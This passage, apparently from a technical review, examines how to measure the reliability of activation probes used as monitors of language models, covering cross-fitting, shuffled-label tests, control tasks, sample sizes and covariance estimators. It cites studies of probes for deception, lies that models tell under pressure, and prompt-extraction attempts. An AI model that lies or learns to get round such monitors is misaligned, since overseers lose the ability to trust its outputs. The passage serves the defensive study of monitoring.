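A developer can record thousands of ordinary prompts with little effort, so there is little excuse for a poorly measured false positive rate on any kind of prompt that is easy to collect. Genuine cases of deception or misuse can be scarce, and their number limits how precisely the AUROC and the detection rate can be measured.

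Probes also tend to be more accurate than brain-scan classifiers, which makes the standard error of their measured accuracy smaller. With 100 test inputs, the standard error is 4.3 points at 75% accuracy and 2.2 points at 95%. But if a probe makes five errors on those inputs, its true error rate could still be from about 2% to 11%.

Flint and colleagues' results on training size are less likely to carry over. Their classifier stopped improving after about 30 training examples but reached only about 61% accuracy. The theory for linear probes predicts that they keep improving over thousands of examples when the classes are well separated and the probe has to learn the covariance.

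## Experiments where the right answer is known in advance

When a deception probe reaches an AUROC of 0.7 on real activations, researchers don't know what the correct figure is. The activations may contain a stronger signal that the probe missed, or no signal at all. Researchers can remove this doubt by simulating activations with a class separation they choose, or by giving real activations meaningless labels. With meaningless labels, the true AUROC on new data is 0.5, so every signal detected is false and researchers can count the errors directly.

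*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) used simulations to check a probe-based test of whether a benchmark's questions were in a model's training data. The activations were simulated without any such contamination, so any alarm was false. One simple version of the test still raised alarms in 3% to 99% of runs, depending on the size of the control set the analyst picked. On a real model, the same alarms would have looked like evidence of contamination.

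### Estimating a separation of zero

In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail*, Hai and Li used both simulated activations and meaningless labels. They simulated pairs of Gaussian clusters with a known separation s, then tested probes on six language models: BERT-base, four sizes of GPT-2, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The probes had to identify which of two gender, race, religion or age groups a sentence mentioned. For example, the two sentences in a gender pair might differ only in the word "man" or "woman".

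In one simulation with 300 examples in 768 dimensions, the classes did not differ, so the true s was 0. The naive estimate, the square root of vᵀS⁻¹v, was 3.24. Classes that far apart would give an AUROC of 0.99. Noise in the class means can explain nearly all of this error. It adds 4γ, or 10.2, to the estimate of s², and the square root of 10.2 is 3.2.

Hai and Li's alternative, cross-fitting, gave 0.50. It works as follows:

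1. Split the examples at random into two halves, each containing both classes.
2. Compute the difference of means in each half. Call the two results a and b.
3. Estimate the covariance matrix S from the first half only, with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage.
4. Compute aᵀS⁻¹b.
5. Repeat with new random splits (Hai and Li used four), average the results and take the square root.

The naive formula multiplies the noise in v by itself, which always gives a positive number. In aᵀS⁻¹b, the noise in b is independent of both a and S, so its products with them are as likely to be negative as positive and average to zero. A single estimate still varies, and if Σ = I, the average over four splits has a standard deviation of about 0.6 in this simulation. An estimated s² of 0.25 is therefore consistent with a true value of zero.

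Across simulations with many dimensions per example, the median error was 8% for cross-fitting and 75% for the naive estimate. But cross-fitting removes only the noise that the means add. It does not correct the inflation of S⁻¹ or any bias from shrinkage, and it doubles γ because it splits the examples in half. In the worked case, S would then be invertible only with shrinkage.

Brain-imaging researchers developed the same method earlier. *On the distribution of cross-validated Mahalanobis distances* (2016) explains that estimated distances between noisy patterns of brain activity are positive even when the true distance is zero, and corrects this by multiplying estimates from separate parts of the data. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2021) notes that when the true distance is zero, the corrected estimates are symmetric about zero. About half are therefore negative,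 and discarding those brings back some of the bias. *Improved cross-validated distances for multivariate pattern analysis* (2026) recommends replacing the current cross-validated Euclidean distance with either of two more accurate variants.

### Five reshuffles are not five experiments

Hai and Li measured each probe's AUROC by five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data in turn serves as the test set. They repeated this with reshuffled folds to get five results per dataset. In an early version of their analysis, they treated the five results as independent and divided the standard error by √5.

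To check this, they ran the whole procedure on pure noise, 1,000 times in most settings. At a nominal false-positive rate of 5%, the test found a signal in 22–32% of runs in all settings but one. The exception, which also included some examples more than once, reached 37%.

The five results are nearly the same measurement, because they come from the same examples. If they were identical, averaging them would not reduce the error, but dividing the standard error by √5 would still lower the detection threshold from 1.64 true standard errors to 0.74. Noise alone would exceed that threshold 23% of the time. Di Cicco's margin of error was too narrow for the same reason.

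Without the division, the false detection rate was still 7–11%. The usual standard error formula assumes that the scores don't depend on the labels, but in cross-validation each example's score comes from a probe trained on the other examples' labels. Hai and Li found that this made the AUROC vary 1.17–1.31 times as much as the formula predicts.

They therefore multiplied the standard error by 1.4, which reduced false detections to 1.7–4.1%. The rate was still 12% with duplicated examples, so the correction does not protect against near-copies in a dataset.

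The factor of 1.4 is specific to their procedure. Most of the noise simulations had 64 dimensions and none had more than 768, so a developer with 4,096 dimensions would have to measure the inflation again. With the correction, a test needs about twice as many examples to detect the same signal. A single held-out test set needs no correction, since the ordinary formula is exact there.

Testing many models and attributes increases the number of false detections. With 24 combinations and no correction, Hai and Li's noise simulations produced at least one false detection 83–95% of the time. Using the factor of 1.4 and dividing the 5% significance level by 24 reduced this to 3% or less.

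### When only some inputs carry the signal

Many datasets include examples that say nothing about the property of interest. Hai and Li studied this by mixing sentences that mention a group with neutral ones, such as sentences about "the person", to which they gave random labels. If a fraction α of the inputs carries the signal, the best possible AUROC is

AUROC = α²Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α)Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

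Each term covers one kind of comparison between a random positive and a random negative example. With probability α², both carry the signal and their means are s apart. With probability 2α(1 − α), only one carries it, and the separation is s/2 because Hai and Li assume that neutral inputs lie midway between the classes. When neither carries the signal, each example is equally likely to rank higher.

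For very large s, the formula simplifies to 1/2 + α(2 − α)/2. If 30% of inputs carry a perfectly clear signal, the AUROC therefore cannot exceed 0.755. More training data or a nonlinear probe would not raise this limit.

The same law gives the smallest α that a test can detect. Suppose there are n test examples, half in each class. Let z₁ be 1.64 for a 5% false detection rate and z₂ be 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting a real signal. When s is small,

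smallest α ≈ 2.05 × (z₁ + z₂)/(s√n)

When s is above about 6, the classes are already almost fully separated, so a larger s no longer helps and

smallest α ≈ (z₁ + z₂)/√(3n)

All six language models had an s above 6 on the original sentences, so the second formula is the relevant one. For s = 20 and n = 300, the first would give 1.5%, while the correct answer is about 9%. The full law gives these values:

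| Test examples | s = 1 | s = 2 | Very large s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54% | 29% | 16% |
| 300 | 31% | 16% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 17% | 9% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 5% | 3% | 1.4% |

A weak result can therefore mean that the test was too small. Suppose 3% of inputs carry a perfectly clear signal and a developer tests an ideal probe on 300 inputs. The expected AUROC is 0.53, less than one standard error above chance, and the test would miss the signal nearly four times out of five. Hai and Li recommend reporting such a result as "underpowered" instead of concluding that the model is unbiased.

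Trained probes need more signal than the table indicates because they have to learn the direction from data. In the simulations, they reached a 50% detection rate only when α was about 2–2.5 times the theoretical value.

A misuse monitor is also at a disadvantage if all its negative examples are ordinary inputs and only a fraction α of its positive examples show any sign of misuse. For a very clear signal, the best AUROC is then 1/2 + α/2, so the smallest detectable α is about twice as large. With 300 test examples, it would be about 17%.

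### How far Hai and Li's results carry over

When every sentence mentioned a group, the probes had an AUROC of 1.000 for all 24 combinations of model and attribute. With 300 sentences and α = 0.3, the AUROC fell to 0.67–0.73, a little below the limit of 0.755. Across nine values of α, the law's predictions had a median error of 0.015.

This agreement is only weak evidence for the Gaussian model. The estimated separations s ranged from 8 to 40, and in that range the law's prediction barely depends on s. Any two fully separated clusters with the neutral inputs between them would produce the same curve, Gaussian or not. The Gaussian assumption matters when s is small, and Hai and Li had little real data with small s. The closest case was gender in Qwen2.5-7B after another language model had paraphrased the sentences. The estimated s was 2.8, which predicts an AUROC of 0.977, and the measured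 AUROC was 0.984.

Another of their methods, which estimated the separation without labels, did fail on real activations. It used the share of variance in the leading direction and assumed equal noise in all directions. That share had a rank correlation of only 0.09 with the probes' AUROC, because the directions with the most variance were often unrelated to the attribute.

The estimated separations may also be too high. The sentences for each attribute used only eight pairs of marker words in 340 contexts, so both halves of a cross-fitting split contained the same words. The errors in the two halves were therefore not fully independent, and cross-fitting could not remove the part they shared. Paraphrasing the sentences roughly halved the estimated separations.

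Five of the six models date from 2018–2019 and have at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the sixth has 7 billion. The separations depend on a model's age and size, although the sampling formulas do not. The attributes were also unusually easy to detect, since a list of words would identify them without access to activations. No such list exists for deception, so its separation s could be much smaller.

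Simulations can also leave out problems that occur in real data. Braun improved the contamination test until it kept its nominal false positive rate in two different simulators, then ran it on real models. The test subtracts an estimate of how much the two sets of questions differ as text. On real data, this estimate varied 1.3–1.56 times as much as the results expected by chance. Allowing for that variation raised the only significant p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745. The problem did not appear in the simulations because the text feature used for the correction was exactly what made the simulated questions differ, whereas in real text it was only a rough proxy for the difference.

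### Political censorship, food and technology

Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, trained probes to distinguish 24 prompts on topics that the Chinese government censors from 24 matched controls, using activations with up to 4,096 dimensions. The probes were 100% accurate at every layer tested in all nine models, which might suggest that the models have a dedicated representation of political sensitivity.

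Frank then trained the same kind of probe on unrelated topics and on shuffled labels, with these results for Qwen3-8B:

| Probe | Prompts | Accuracy on its training prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Politically sensitive or control | 48 | 100% |
| Science or history | 16 | 100% |
| Food or technology | 16 | 100% |
| Geography or music | 16 | 100% |
| Randomly shuffled labels | 48 | 100% from the third layer on |

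As Cover's theorem predicts, the probe also fits shuffled labels perfectly, so its original accuracy is uninformative. A probe could probably distinguish food prompts from technology prompts even on new examples, because the topics really do differ. So even if the probe can genuinely recognise political prompts, that doesn't show that the model treats them specially.

Cross-validation distinguishes the real labels from the shuffled ones. On held-out prompts, probes trained on shuffled labels were right about 50% of the time, while those trained on real labels were right 73–100% of the time, depending on the model. In a stricter test, Frank trained probes on five sensitive topics and tested them on the sixth. Average accuracy was 94–100% at each model's best layer.

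These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Frank chose the best layer from the same results. Accuracy averaged over a range of layers fixed in advance fell to 79% for one model and 83% for another. Each held-out topic also had only two to eight prompts, so a single error could change the accuracy on that topic by 12 to 50 percentage points.

The results still support the more modest claim that the activations distinguish sensitive topics from their controls in a way that carries over to new topics. This does not show that a model's developers trained it to censor those topics, because Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, which Frank included as a Western comparison, scored 99% on the same test. Frank's evidence about censorship comes instead from removing the political direction from the activations, which stopped the models from refusing.

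### Shuffled labels as a routine check

A shuffled-label test randomly reorders the labels, repeats the entire procedure, including the choice of layer and penalty, and scores the probe on held-out data. Repeating the test many times shows what scores to expect by chance. *The Model's Tell* (2026) uses probes to detect attempts to make a model reveal its hidden instructions. After retraining on shuffled labels, the probes had an AUROC of 0.50–0.52 for all four models on each of four test sets, so the procedure was not creating a signal where none existed.

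The test is most useful when data are scarce. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) applied it to a probe that used brain recordings to distinguish two forms of dementia, with an AUROC of 0.67. With shuffled labels, the AUROC averaged 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.11, and about one shuffle in ten did at least as well as the real labels.

The number of shuffles limits how small the p-value can be. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) notes that 20 shuffles cannot give a p-value below 1/21, or 0.048. Refitting the probe after each shuffle also matters. In Braun's simulations, a test that resampled the questions but kept the fitted probe had a false-positive rate of up to 9%, compared with 2% for a test that shuffled the labels and refitted the probe.

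Grouped data make it harder to choose what to shuffle. *One Mistake, Three Layers* (2026) shuffles labels only within each protein, because shuffling them between proteins would make chance results too low and real results seem significant too easily. But *Cross-subject decoding of imagined speech from scalp EEG* (2026) found that shuffling within each participant can also produce p-values that are too small. When the number of each label is fixed, a training set with too many positives leaves too few for the test set, so the probe learns a pattern that is wrong for the test data and scores below chance.

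Label shuffling cannot detect confounders, which are other differences between the classes that a probe can use. Suppose every dishonest answer in a dataset follows an instruction to lie. A probe could detect the instruction instead of the lie, and shuffling the labels would not reveal this because it breaks their link to both. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested for this confounder by putting truthful and dishonest answers after the same system prompt. Several earlier lie detectors then did poorly, while a probe trained on examples with conflicting instructions had an AUROC of 0.976.

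In another example, Hai and Li assigned random labels to neutral sentences, and three kinds of classifier produced no detections in 72 tests. But gender probes that had not been trained on any neutral sentences distinguished stereotypically male occupations from stereotypically female ones in those sentences, with an AUROC of 0.69–0.87. The random-label tests showed that the procedure was sound, but they did not show that the sentences were neutral.

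A baseline that uses only the text can catch some confounders. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) runs one alongside its shuffled-label test to measure how well surface wording alone predicts the label. If the baseline does as well as the probe, the activations may add nothing.

### Control tasks

Shuffling the rows also fails to detect leakage between near-copies of a prompt in the training and test sets. It gives the copies different labels, so recognising a prompt no longer helps the probe.

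A control task gives each group of related examples one random label. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced the idea in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* for probes that identify parts of speech. They assigned each distinct word a random part of speech, which it kept wherever it appeared. A probe could then do well on new sentences only by memorising words. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

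| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes look equally good on the real task, but the neural network could have achieved most of its accuracy by memorising words. For a monitor trained on data built from templates, a developer could give each template one random label and split the data by row. Accuracy well above 50% on the test rows would show that the probe can recognise templates, and that the split has to keep all rows from a template together, in either the training set or the test set.

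*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests probes that predict whether inserting an activation from a model's written reasoning will help the model answer directly. Activations from earlier in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. To control for this, the paper shuffles labels within groups of activations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. The real probes beat this control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

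A probe can have low selectivity without being at fault. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that scored 74% on the random word labels. That score would make it the least selective method compared, but the paper's other experiments pointed to the opposite conclusion. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that giving each word a fixed random label creates a memorisation task unlike real language. High selectivity also cannot rule out a confounder that varies within the groups.

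Neither shuffled labels nor control tasks can show whether a model uses the information that a probe finds. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, using simulated sequences for which they could calculate the ideal prediction at every step. In one setting, probes on the first few layers of Qwen-3-1.7B accurately decoded the probabilities behind that prediction. But replacing the whole activation at those layers with one from another sequence did not shift the model's output towards the ideal prediction for the other sequence, although the same replacement in later layers did.

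## Experiments that vary the number of training examples

A learning curve shows how a monitor's performance on held-out data changes as its training set grows. Published curves for real activations seem to conflict. In some studies, a handful of positive examples were enough to train a useful probe, while in another, several hundred examples were too few for a simple control task.

### Perfect training accuracy is common

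Gao and colleagues, who developed the RAPTOR probe, measured how often a flat boundary can separate two classes of real activations without error. They trained linear support vector machines with very weak penalties on six datasets at each of 28 layers. The classes were separable in 152 of 168 combinations of layer and dataset, or 90.5%. The true share may be higher, because some fits stopped before they converged.

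| Dataset | Separable layers, out of 28 | RAPTOR's accuracy on new examples, best layer, six models |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic headlines | 28 | 90–96% |
| Movie-review sentiment | 26 | 93–95% |
| True and false statements about cities | 26 | 99–100% |
| Hate speech | 26 | 74–79% |
| True and false common claims | 24 | 72–75% |
| True and false facts (CounterFact) | 22 | 80–91% |

A probe could fit the hate-speech labels perfectly at 26 layers, yet RAPTOR misclassified at least a fifth of new posts even at its best layer. Separability also didn't track accuracy on new examples, since CounterFact had the fewest separable layers but higher accuracy than hate speech. As Cover's theorem implies, separability alone is weak evidence. Repeating the test with shuffled labels would show how much of the 90.5% is due to the number of dimensions alone.

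### Does accuracy depend on n or on n/d?

The theorem behind RAPTOR predicts that the accuracy of a penalised probe depends on the sample size through the ratio n/d. Gao and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B (d = 3,584) and Llama-3.1-8B (d = 4,096), using three datasets and two layers of each model. In each of these 12 settings, they trained probes on six fractions of the training data with five random seeds, and compared the accuracy on held-out data with a prediction based on the theorem.

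To make the prediction, they trained a separate classifier to estimate how strongly each input has the property. They regressed the probe's scores on this estimate, then substituted the slope for the signal α and the residual spread for the noise σ in the theorem's accuracy formula. Across the 12 settings, the rank correlation between predicted and measured accuracy ranged from 0.60 to 1.00, with a median of 0.86.

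These correlations are weaker evidence than they look because each one compares only six training sizes, and the prediction and the accuracy both tend to rise with more data, which makes a high rank correlation easy to get. For each setting, Gao and colleagues also reported the penalty that gave the highest correlation. More importantly, the prediction uses the signal and noise measured in each fitted probe, not n or d. The results therefore support the formula linking accuracy to α/σ, but they don't test whether n/d determines α/σ.

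Even a perfect match could not have shown whether accuracy depends on n/d or on n alone. The dimension d was fixed within each setting, so n/d was n divided by a constant, and any curve that fits one fits the other. A cleaner experiment would append entries of pure noise to the same activations, which raises d without changing the class separation s. If accuracy depends on n/d, doubling d should double the number of examples needed for a given accuracy.

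Comparing language models of different widths is a poor substitute, because s changes too. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained spam probes on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and 1,024 to 5,120 dimensions. Probes on the larger models mostly needed fewer positive examples, although they had up to five times as many weights to fit. The larger models probably separate spam from ordinary email more clearly, which would outweigh the extra dimensions.

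### Few positive examples and many negative ones

Developers who monitor for rare misbehaviour have plenty of ordinary data but few positive examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim tested whether the ordinary data can make up for the shortage. They trained 13 variants of probe on two tasks:

- detecting spam emails from the activations of Gemma-2-9b (d = 3,584), with 1,750 negative examples
- detecting dishonest answers that Llama-3.3-70B (d = 8,192) gave under pressure, with 340 negative examples

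For each number of positives, they compared probes trained on all the negatives with probes trained on equal numbers of both classes. The held-out test sets were half positive and half negative. They repeated everything with 10 random splits of the data. The table shows how much the extra negatives helped, averaged over the five probes with the highest AUROC.

| Test data | Positives in training | Change in AUROC | Change in detection rate at 1% false positives |
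|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +9.3 points |
| Spam emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +1.5 points |
| Dishonest answers | 1–10 | +0.055 | +3.4 points |
| Dishonest answers | 50–150 | +0.007 | +4.1 points |
| Spam text messages, after training on emails | 1–10 | +0.012 | −3.1 points |
| Spam text messages, after training on emails | 50–150 | −0.011 | −5.9 points |

The formula for the noise in a difference of means predicts that adding negatives will improve AUROC less as the number of positives grows. Suppose trace Σ is five times ‖δ‖². With 10 positives, going from 10 to 1,750 negatives halves the noise and raises the cosine with the true direction from 0.71 to 0.82. With 100 positives, going from 100 to 1,750 negatives also removes nearly half the noise, but the cosine only rises from 0.95 to 0.97 because there was little noise to begin with.

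The additional negatives lowered the detection rate on text messages. These negatives were all emails, so they may have made the probe better at recognising ordinary email but not spam elsewhere. A developer who adds ordinary traffic to the training set should expect the benefit mainly on traffic of the same kind.

Tyagi and Heimersheim caution that spam is a simple concept for a language model, and that they tested only one layer per model. They also made the task easier by keeping only emails that the model classified correctly when asked directly, so asking the model would have been 100% accurate on the filtered test emails. A probe for a kind of deception that the model cannot recognise when asked may need many more positive examples.

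### Synthetic positives

Tyagi and Heimersheim also used GPT-4o mini to write additional spam emails based on the 1 to 10 real ones. For their five best probes, doubling the number of positives this way helped most, raising the AUROC by 0.026 and the detection rate at 1% false positives by 10.4 points, about as much as doubling the number of real emails. Generating 10 or 20 times as many positives made performance worse, especially when GPT-4o mini started from very few real emails.

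The correction for grouped data suggests why adding synthetic emails eventually stops helping. If each real email and its synthetic variants have a correlation of 0.5, expanding 10 real emails to 100 gives the equivalent of 18 independent ones, and expanding them to 200 gives only 19. A large synthetic share can also do harm, because generated emails have their own style. Expanding the positives to 20 times their original number makes 95% of them synthetic, so the class mean mostly reflects that style.

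The effect of adding synthetic emails also depended on the type of probe. Probes that score an input by its cosine similarity to each class mean got much worse with large numbers of them. Probes on the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses an activation as a long list of mostly zeros, kept improving even at 20 times the original number.

Tyagi and Heimersheim read the generated emails and found that some were very similar, although their software had rejected exact duplicates. They doubt that the method would be trustworthy for serious misalignment. If only a misaligned model can produce new examples of its own misbehaviour, nobody can easily check whether those examples are realistic or varied.

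### Adapting a probe to a new setting

A developer can also train a probe on synthetic data and then adjust it with a few real examples. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) did this for conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. The probes used activations from layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B, where d = 8,192. GPT-4o wrote the synthetic training conversations.

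McKenzie and colleagues evaluated the probes on six other datasets, with test sets of 86 to 2,984 examples. Four of the datasets also had separate development examples. The researchers took the probe trained on synthetic data and trained it for 20 more epochs (passes through the data) on a random sample of development examples, half from each class. Training on 32 examples already improved the average AUROC on the four datasets. With more examples, the probe outperformed the strongest alternative, Llama-3.3-70B prompted to classify the conversations.

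Probes trained on the development examples alone did much worse when examples were scarce, and the synthetic data still helped with 256 development examples. The 32 examples were therefore enough to adjust a probe already trained on synthetic data, but not enough to train one from scratch. A short run of further training leaves the weights near their starting point, so it works like shrinkage towards the synthetic-trained probe instead of towards zero. The probe then only has to learn from the real examples how they differ from the synthetic data.

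McKenzie and colleagues also plotted performance against training set size for different ways of combining tokens. A probe that averages over all tokens did best on small training sets. Two alternatives that give some tokens more weight overtook it only with more data. One of them, the softmax probe, uses its own scores to weight the tokens, so a poorly estimated direction can also make it give too much weight to the wrong tokens.

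The labelling method probably made the task easier than it would be in use. GPT-4o labelled the training and test conversations by rating their stakes from 1 to 10, and McKenzie and colleagues discarded those rated 4 to 7. Removing these middle cases makes the two classes easier to separate, so real traffic would contain harder conversations than either set does.

### Prompting before probing

Making the property easier to read from the activations can also reduce the number of labelled examples needed. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) put each passage into a prompt that asks, for example, whether it contains violence. They trained a logistic probe on the activation of the prompt's last token, where the model is about to answer "Yes" or "No".

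The experiment used a version of GPT-4o, whose dimension OpenAI has not published. The tasks were detecting harassment and violence, recognising wrong answers to factual questions, and classifying the sentiment of movie reviews. The experiment shrank each task's training set but kept its test set the same. The test sets ranged from 522 passages for harassment and violence to 2,030 answers for factual questions. Several answers could come from one question, so all answers to a question were kept in the same set.

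Tillman and Mossing found that prompting improved the probes most when training data were scarce or when the test data differed from the training data. The prompt makes the model compute its answer before the probe reads the activation, which should increase the separation between classes. Without the prompt, the last token's activation contains whatever the model uses to continue the text, which may have little to do with violence.

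This method saves labels but requires more computation, because the model must process the passage a second time inside the prompt. That loses much of the efficiency that makes probes attractive, although a developer who puts the question after the passage can reuse most of the computation for several categories. Tillman and Mossing also found that using the model's answer, with no training data, was a reasonable baseline, and that probes clearly beat it only with enough training data.

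### A control task that needed more than 800 examples

*Before the Choice* (Sion, November 2026) shows how a probe trained on too few examples can miss information that it could read with more. The study tested whether the activations of Gemma-4-31B-it (d = 5,376) contain information about options the model is about to reject. Each prompt describes a small graph, called a world, with two possible first moves and random names for the places they lead to. The model has to choose the better move.

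Before interpreting any result about the rejected move, Sion required the probe to pass a control task, which was to identify the first place that the chosen move leads to among 12 candidates. Guessing would be right 8% of the time, and Sion set the pass mark at 80% in advance. The last column of the table gives the AUROC corresponding to each accuracy, assuming the candidates' scores are independent Gaussians with equal variances.

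| Training data | Accuracy with 12 candidates | Approximate AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| About 218 worlds | 0.394 | 0.81 |
| About 421 worlds | 0.621 | 0.91 |
| About 852 worlds | 0.752 | 0.95 |
| Extended dataset, 700 groups of related worlds | 0.886 | 0.98 |

Even the probe trained on 218 worlds had a fairly good AUROC. It looks much worse in the 12-way test because the correct candidate has to outscore all 11 others. The conversion between the two measures is only rough, since the probe often confused the correct place with the first place on the other path.

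The worlds were also not independent, because Sion built them in groups of related variants. The final test set had 711 worlds from 174 groups. At that rate, 852 training worlds would come from about 210 groups, so the effective sample size could be much closer to 210 than to 852.

The number of weights also helps explain why this task needed so much data. The names change from world to world, so no single direction can represent the answer. The probe instead has to learn to match the activation just before the model's answer with the activation at the correct name. It does this with two matrices, which together have 86,016 weights at the smaller of the two sizes Sion tried in an earlier experiment.

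In the same model, linear probes identified with 97–100% accuracy which of the two moves the model was about to choose. That task had the same number of dimensions, but the probe needed only one direction. The difficulty therefore came from what the probe had to learn, not from the number of dimensions alone.

The choice of layer made as much difference as the amount of data. Sion first used layer 56 and got an accuracy of 0.399 on the control task, while a later check with layer 40 gave 0.752. For the extended dataset, Sion used 100 new groups to select a layer, again layer 40, and measured the 0.886 on 200 other groups, so this choice did not inflate that figure.

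In the first results, the probe at layer 56 identified which of two places continues the rejected path with 47.9% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Because the probe had also failed the control task, Sion treated this as inconclusive and did not claim that the information was absent. With the extended dataset, the probe passed the control and scored 52.1% on the main task, still not significantly above chance. This is better evidence against a strong signal, but a probe that passes the control could still miss a weaker one.

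### How quickly directions settle

Gao and colleagues measured how much a probe's direction changes with the training sample, which learning curves for accuracy don't show. They used three models and the six datasets, covering 768 combinations of dataset and layer. For each combination, they refitted the probe 20 times, each time after dropping a random 20% of the training data. They then averaged the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of fitted directions.

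The median over the 18 combinations of model and dataset was 0.99 for the difference of means, 0.90 for RAPTOR and 0.81 for a logistic probe with a fixed penalty. Tuning the penalty thus made the direction more stable. The difference of means, the simplest of the three methods, was the most stable but also the least accurate, averaging about four percentage points below RAPTOR at the best layer. A nonlinear method called xRFM had a median of 0.70, which is not directly comparable because its directions were in rescaled coordinates.

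All these cosines are higher than separate samples would give. Any two runs have 80% of their examples in common, and therefore much of their error. For a difference of means, if ν is the noise divided by ‖δ‖², the expected cosine is about

(1 + 0.8ν)/(1 + ν)

This approaches 0.8 even when the classes don't differ. A cosine of 0.99 corresponds to about 0.95 between two separate samples. If the formula held for RAPTOR, its 0.90 would correspond to only 0.5. The formula is not exact for fitted probes, since the fixed-penalty probe fell to 0.68 in one case. Still, RAPTOR's agreement between separate samples is probably well below 0.90.

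*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* measured how steering vectors for 36 behaviours change with the number of training pairs, using layer 13 of Llama-2-7B-Chat (d = 4,096). For each behaviour, the thesis drew random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs, in steps of 15, with 25 draws at each size, and compared the resulting vectors with a reference vector from 500 pairs. With 100 pairs, most behaviours passed a cosine of 0.9 with the reference, but this figure is inflated because the 500 pairs include those 100. For a behaviour that just reaches 0.9, correcting for the overlap gives a cosine of about 0.87 with the true direction and 0.76 between vectors from two separate samples of 100 pairs. The thesis used 250 pairs for its main steering experiments, which would raise that behaviour's cosine with the true direction to about 0.94.

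In a second run with 10 to 100 pairs, vectors for the behaviours that were easiest to steer generally stabilised with the fewest pairs, as expected from their less noisy pair differences. Using the same sample size for every behaviour would therefore give the least accurate vectors for the behaviours that are hardest to steer.

### Why ten positives can be enough and 800 examples too few

Class separation and effective dimension can account for much of the disagreement between these studies. Consider a mean-difference probe on Gaussian activations that vary equally in r directions and not at all in the others, so that r is the effective dimension. With n₊ positives and n₋ negatives, its AUROC is about

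Φ(s²/√(2(s² + r/n₊ + r/n₋)))

The table uses 1,750 negatives, as in the spam experiment, and compares r = 50 with r = 3,584, the full dimension of Gemma-2-9b.

| Class separation s | Effective dimension r | 1 positive | 10 positives | 100 positives | True direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 3,584 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| 1.5 | 50 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
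| 1.5 | 3,584 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.86 |

Ten positive examples are plenty for learning a clear class difference in 50 directions, but they are nearly useless for learning a weak difference in 3,584 directions. Guda's estimates of 28 to 64 effective dimensions across prompts suggest that real tasks can be close to the rows with r = 50. But the formula assumes that the class difference lies in the directions with the most variance, and a difference in low-variance directions would be harder to learn.

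The meaning of a sample count depends on prior training. McKenzie and colleagues used their 32 examples in addition to a synthetic training set. In Tillman and Mossing's experiments, the prompt used what the language model had already learned about violence or harassment. Sion's probe had to learn its matching rule from the worlds alone.

The studies also measured different things. Tyagi and Heimersheim mainly compared two ways of training, and a gain of 0.045 in AUROC doesn't show that either probe is good enough to use. McKenzie and colleagues' probes averaged an AUROC above 0.91 on the test sets without training on any examples from the target setting, but the best one detected only 43% of high-stakes conversations at a false positive rate of 1%.

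A probe can also reach a high AUROC with far fewer examples than it takes to stabilize its direction or detection rate. With s = 3 and r = 50, a probe trained on 10 positives has an AUROC of 0.96, but its cosine with the true direction is only 0.80. Two probes trained on separate samples of this size would have a cosine of 0.64 with each other. Raising the cosine with the true direction to 0.95 would take about 53 positives. The AUROC would rise only from 0.96 to 0.98, while the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate would rise from 53% to 70%.

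## Experiments that compare covariance estimators on real activations

A monitor's measured performance depends on how many examples the developer has and how they estimate the covariance matrix. Several studies isolate the estimator's effect by comparing different estimators on the same activations.

### Chatbot requests with five examples per intent

In *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023) tried to detect requests that a chatbot does not support. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, an early language model with d = 768, on five examples of each intent (a type of request the chatbot supports). They then scored each new request by its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest intent's mean.

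On ROSTD, a dataset with 12 intents, a model fine-tuned on five examples per intent reached an AUROC of 0.850 when the covariance matrix was estimated from 60 points and 0.989 when it was estimated from about 30,000. A model fine-tuned on the full dataset reached 0.998. Five examples per intent were therefore nearly enough to fine-tune the model but far too few to estimate the covariance.

Some of the improvement may come from using examples that weren't used in fine-tuning, not just from using more examples. Fine-tuning for 45 epochs pulls the training examples close to their class means. If the 60 points were the fine-tuning examples, as in the paper's main experiments, their covariance would understate how much new requests vary.

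With 60 points, linear shrinkage with a fixed strength of 0.1 raised the AUROC to 0.944, about two-thirds of the way to the AUROC with 30,000 points. When set to catch 95% of unsupported requests, the 60-point detector also flagged 36% of ordinary requests with the pseudo-inverse and 19% with shrinkage, compared with 4% for the detector with 30,000 points.

The table shows AUROCs for all the datasets, sorted by the number of points used to estimate the covariance matrix. The diagonal estimate ignores covariances.

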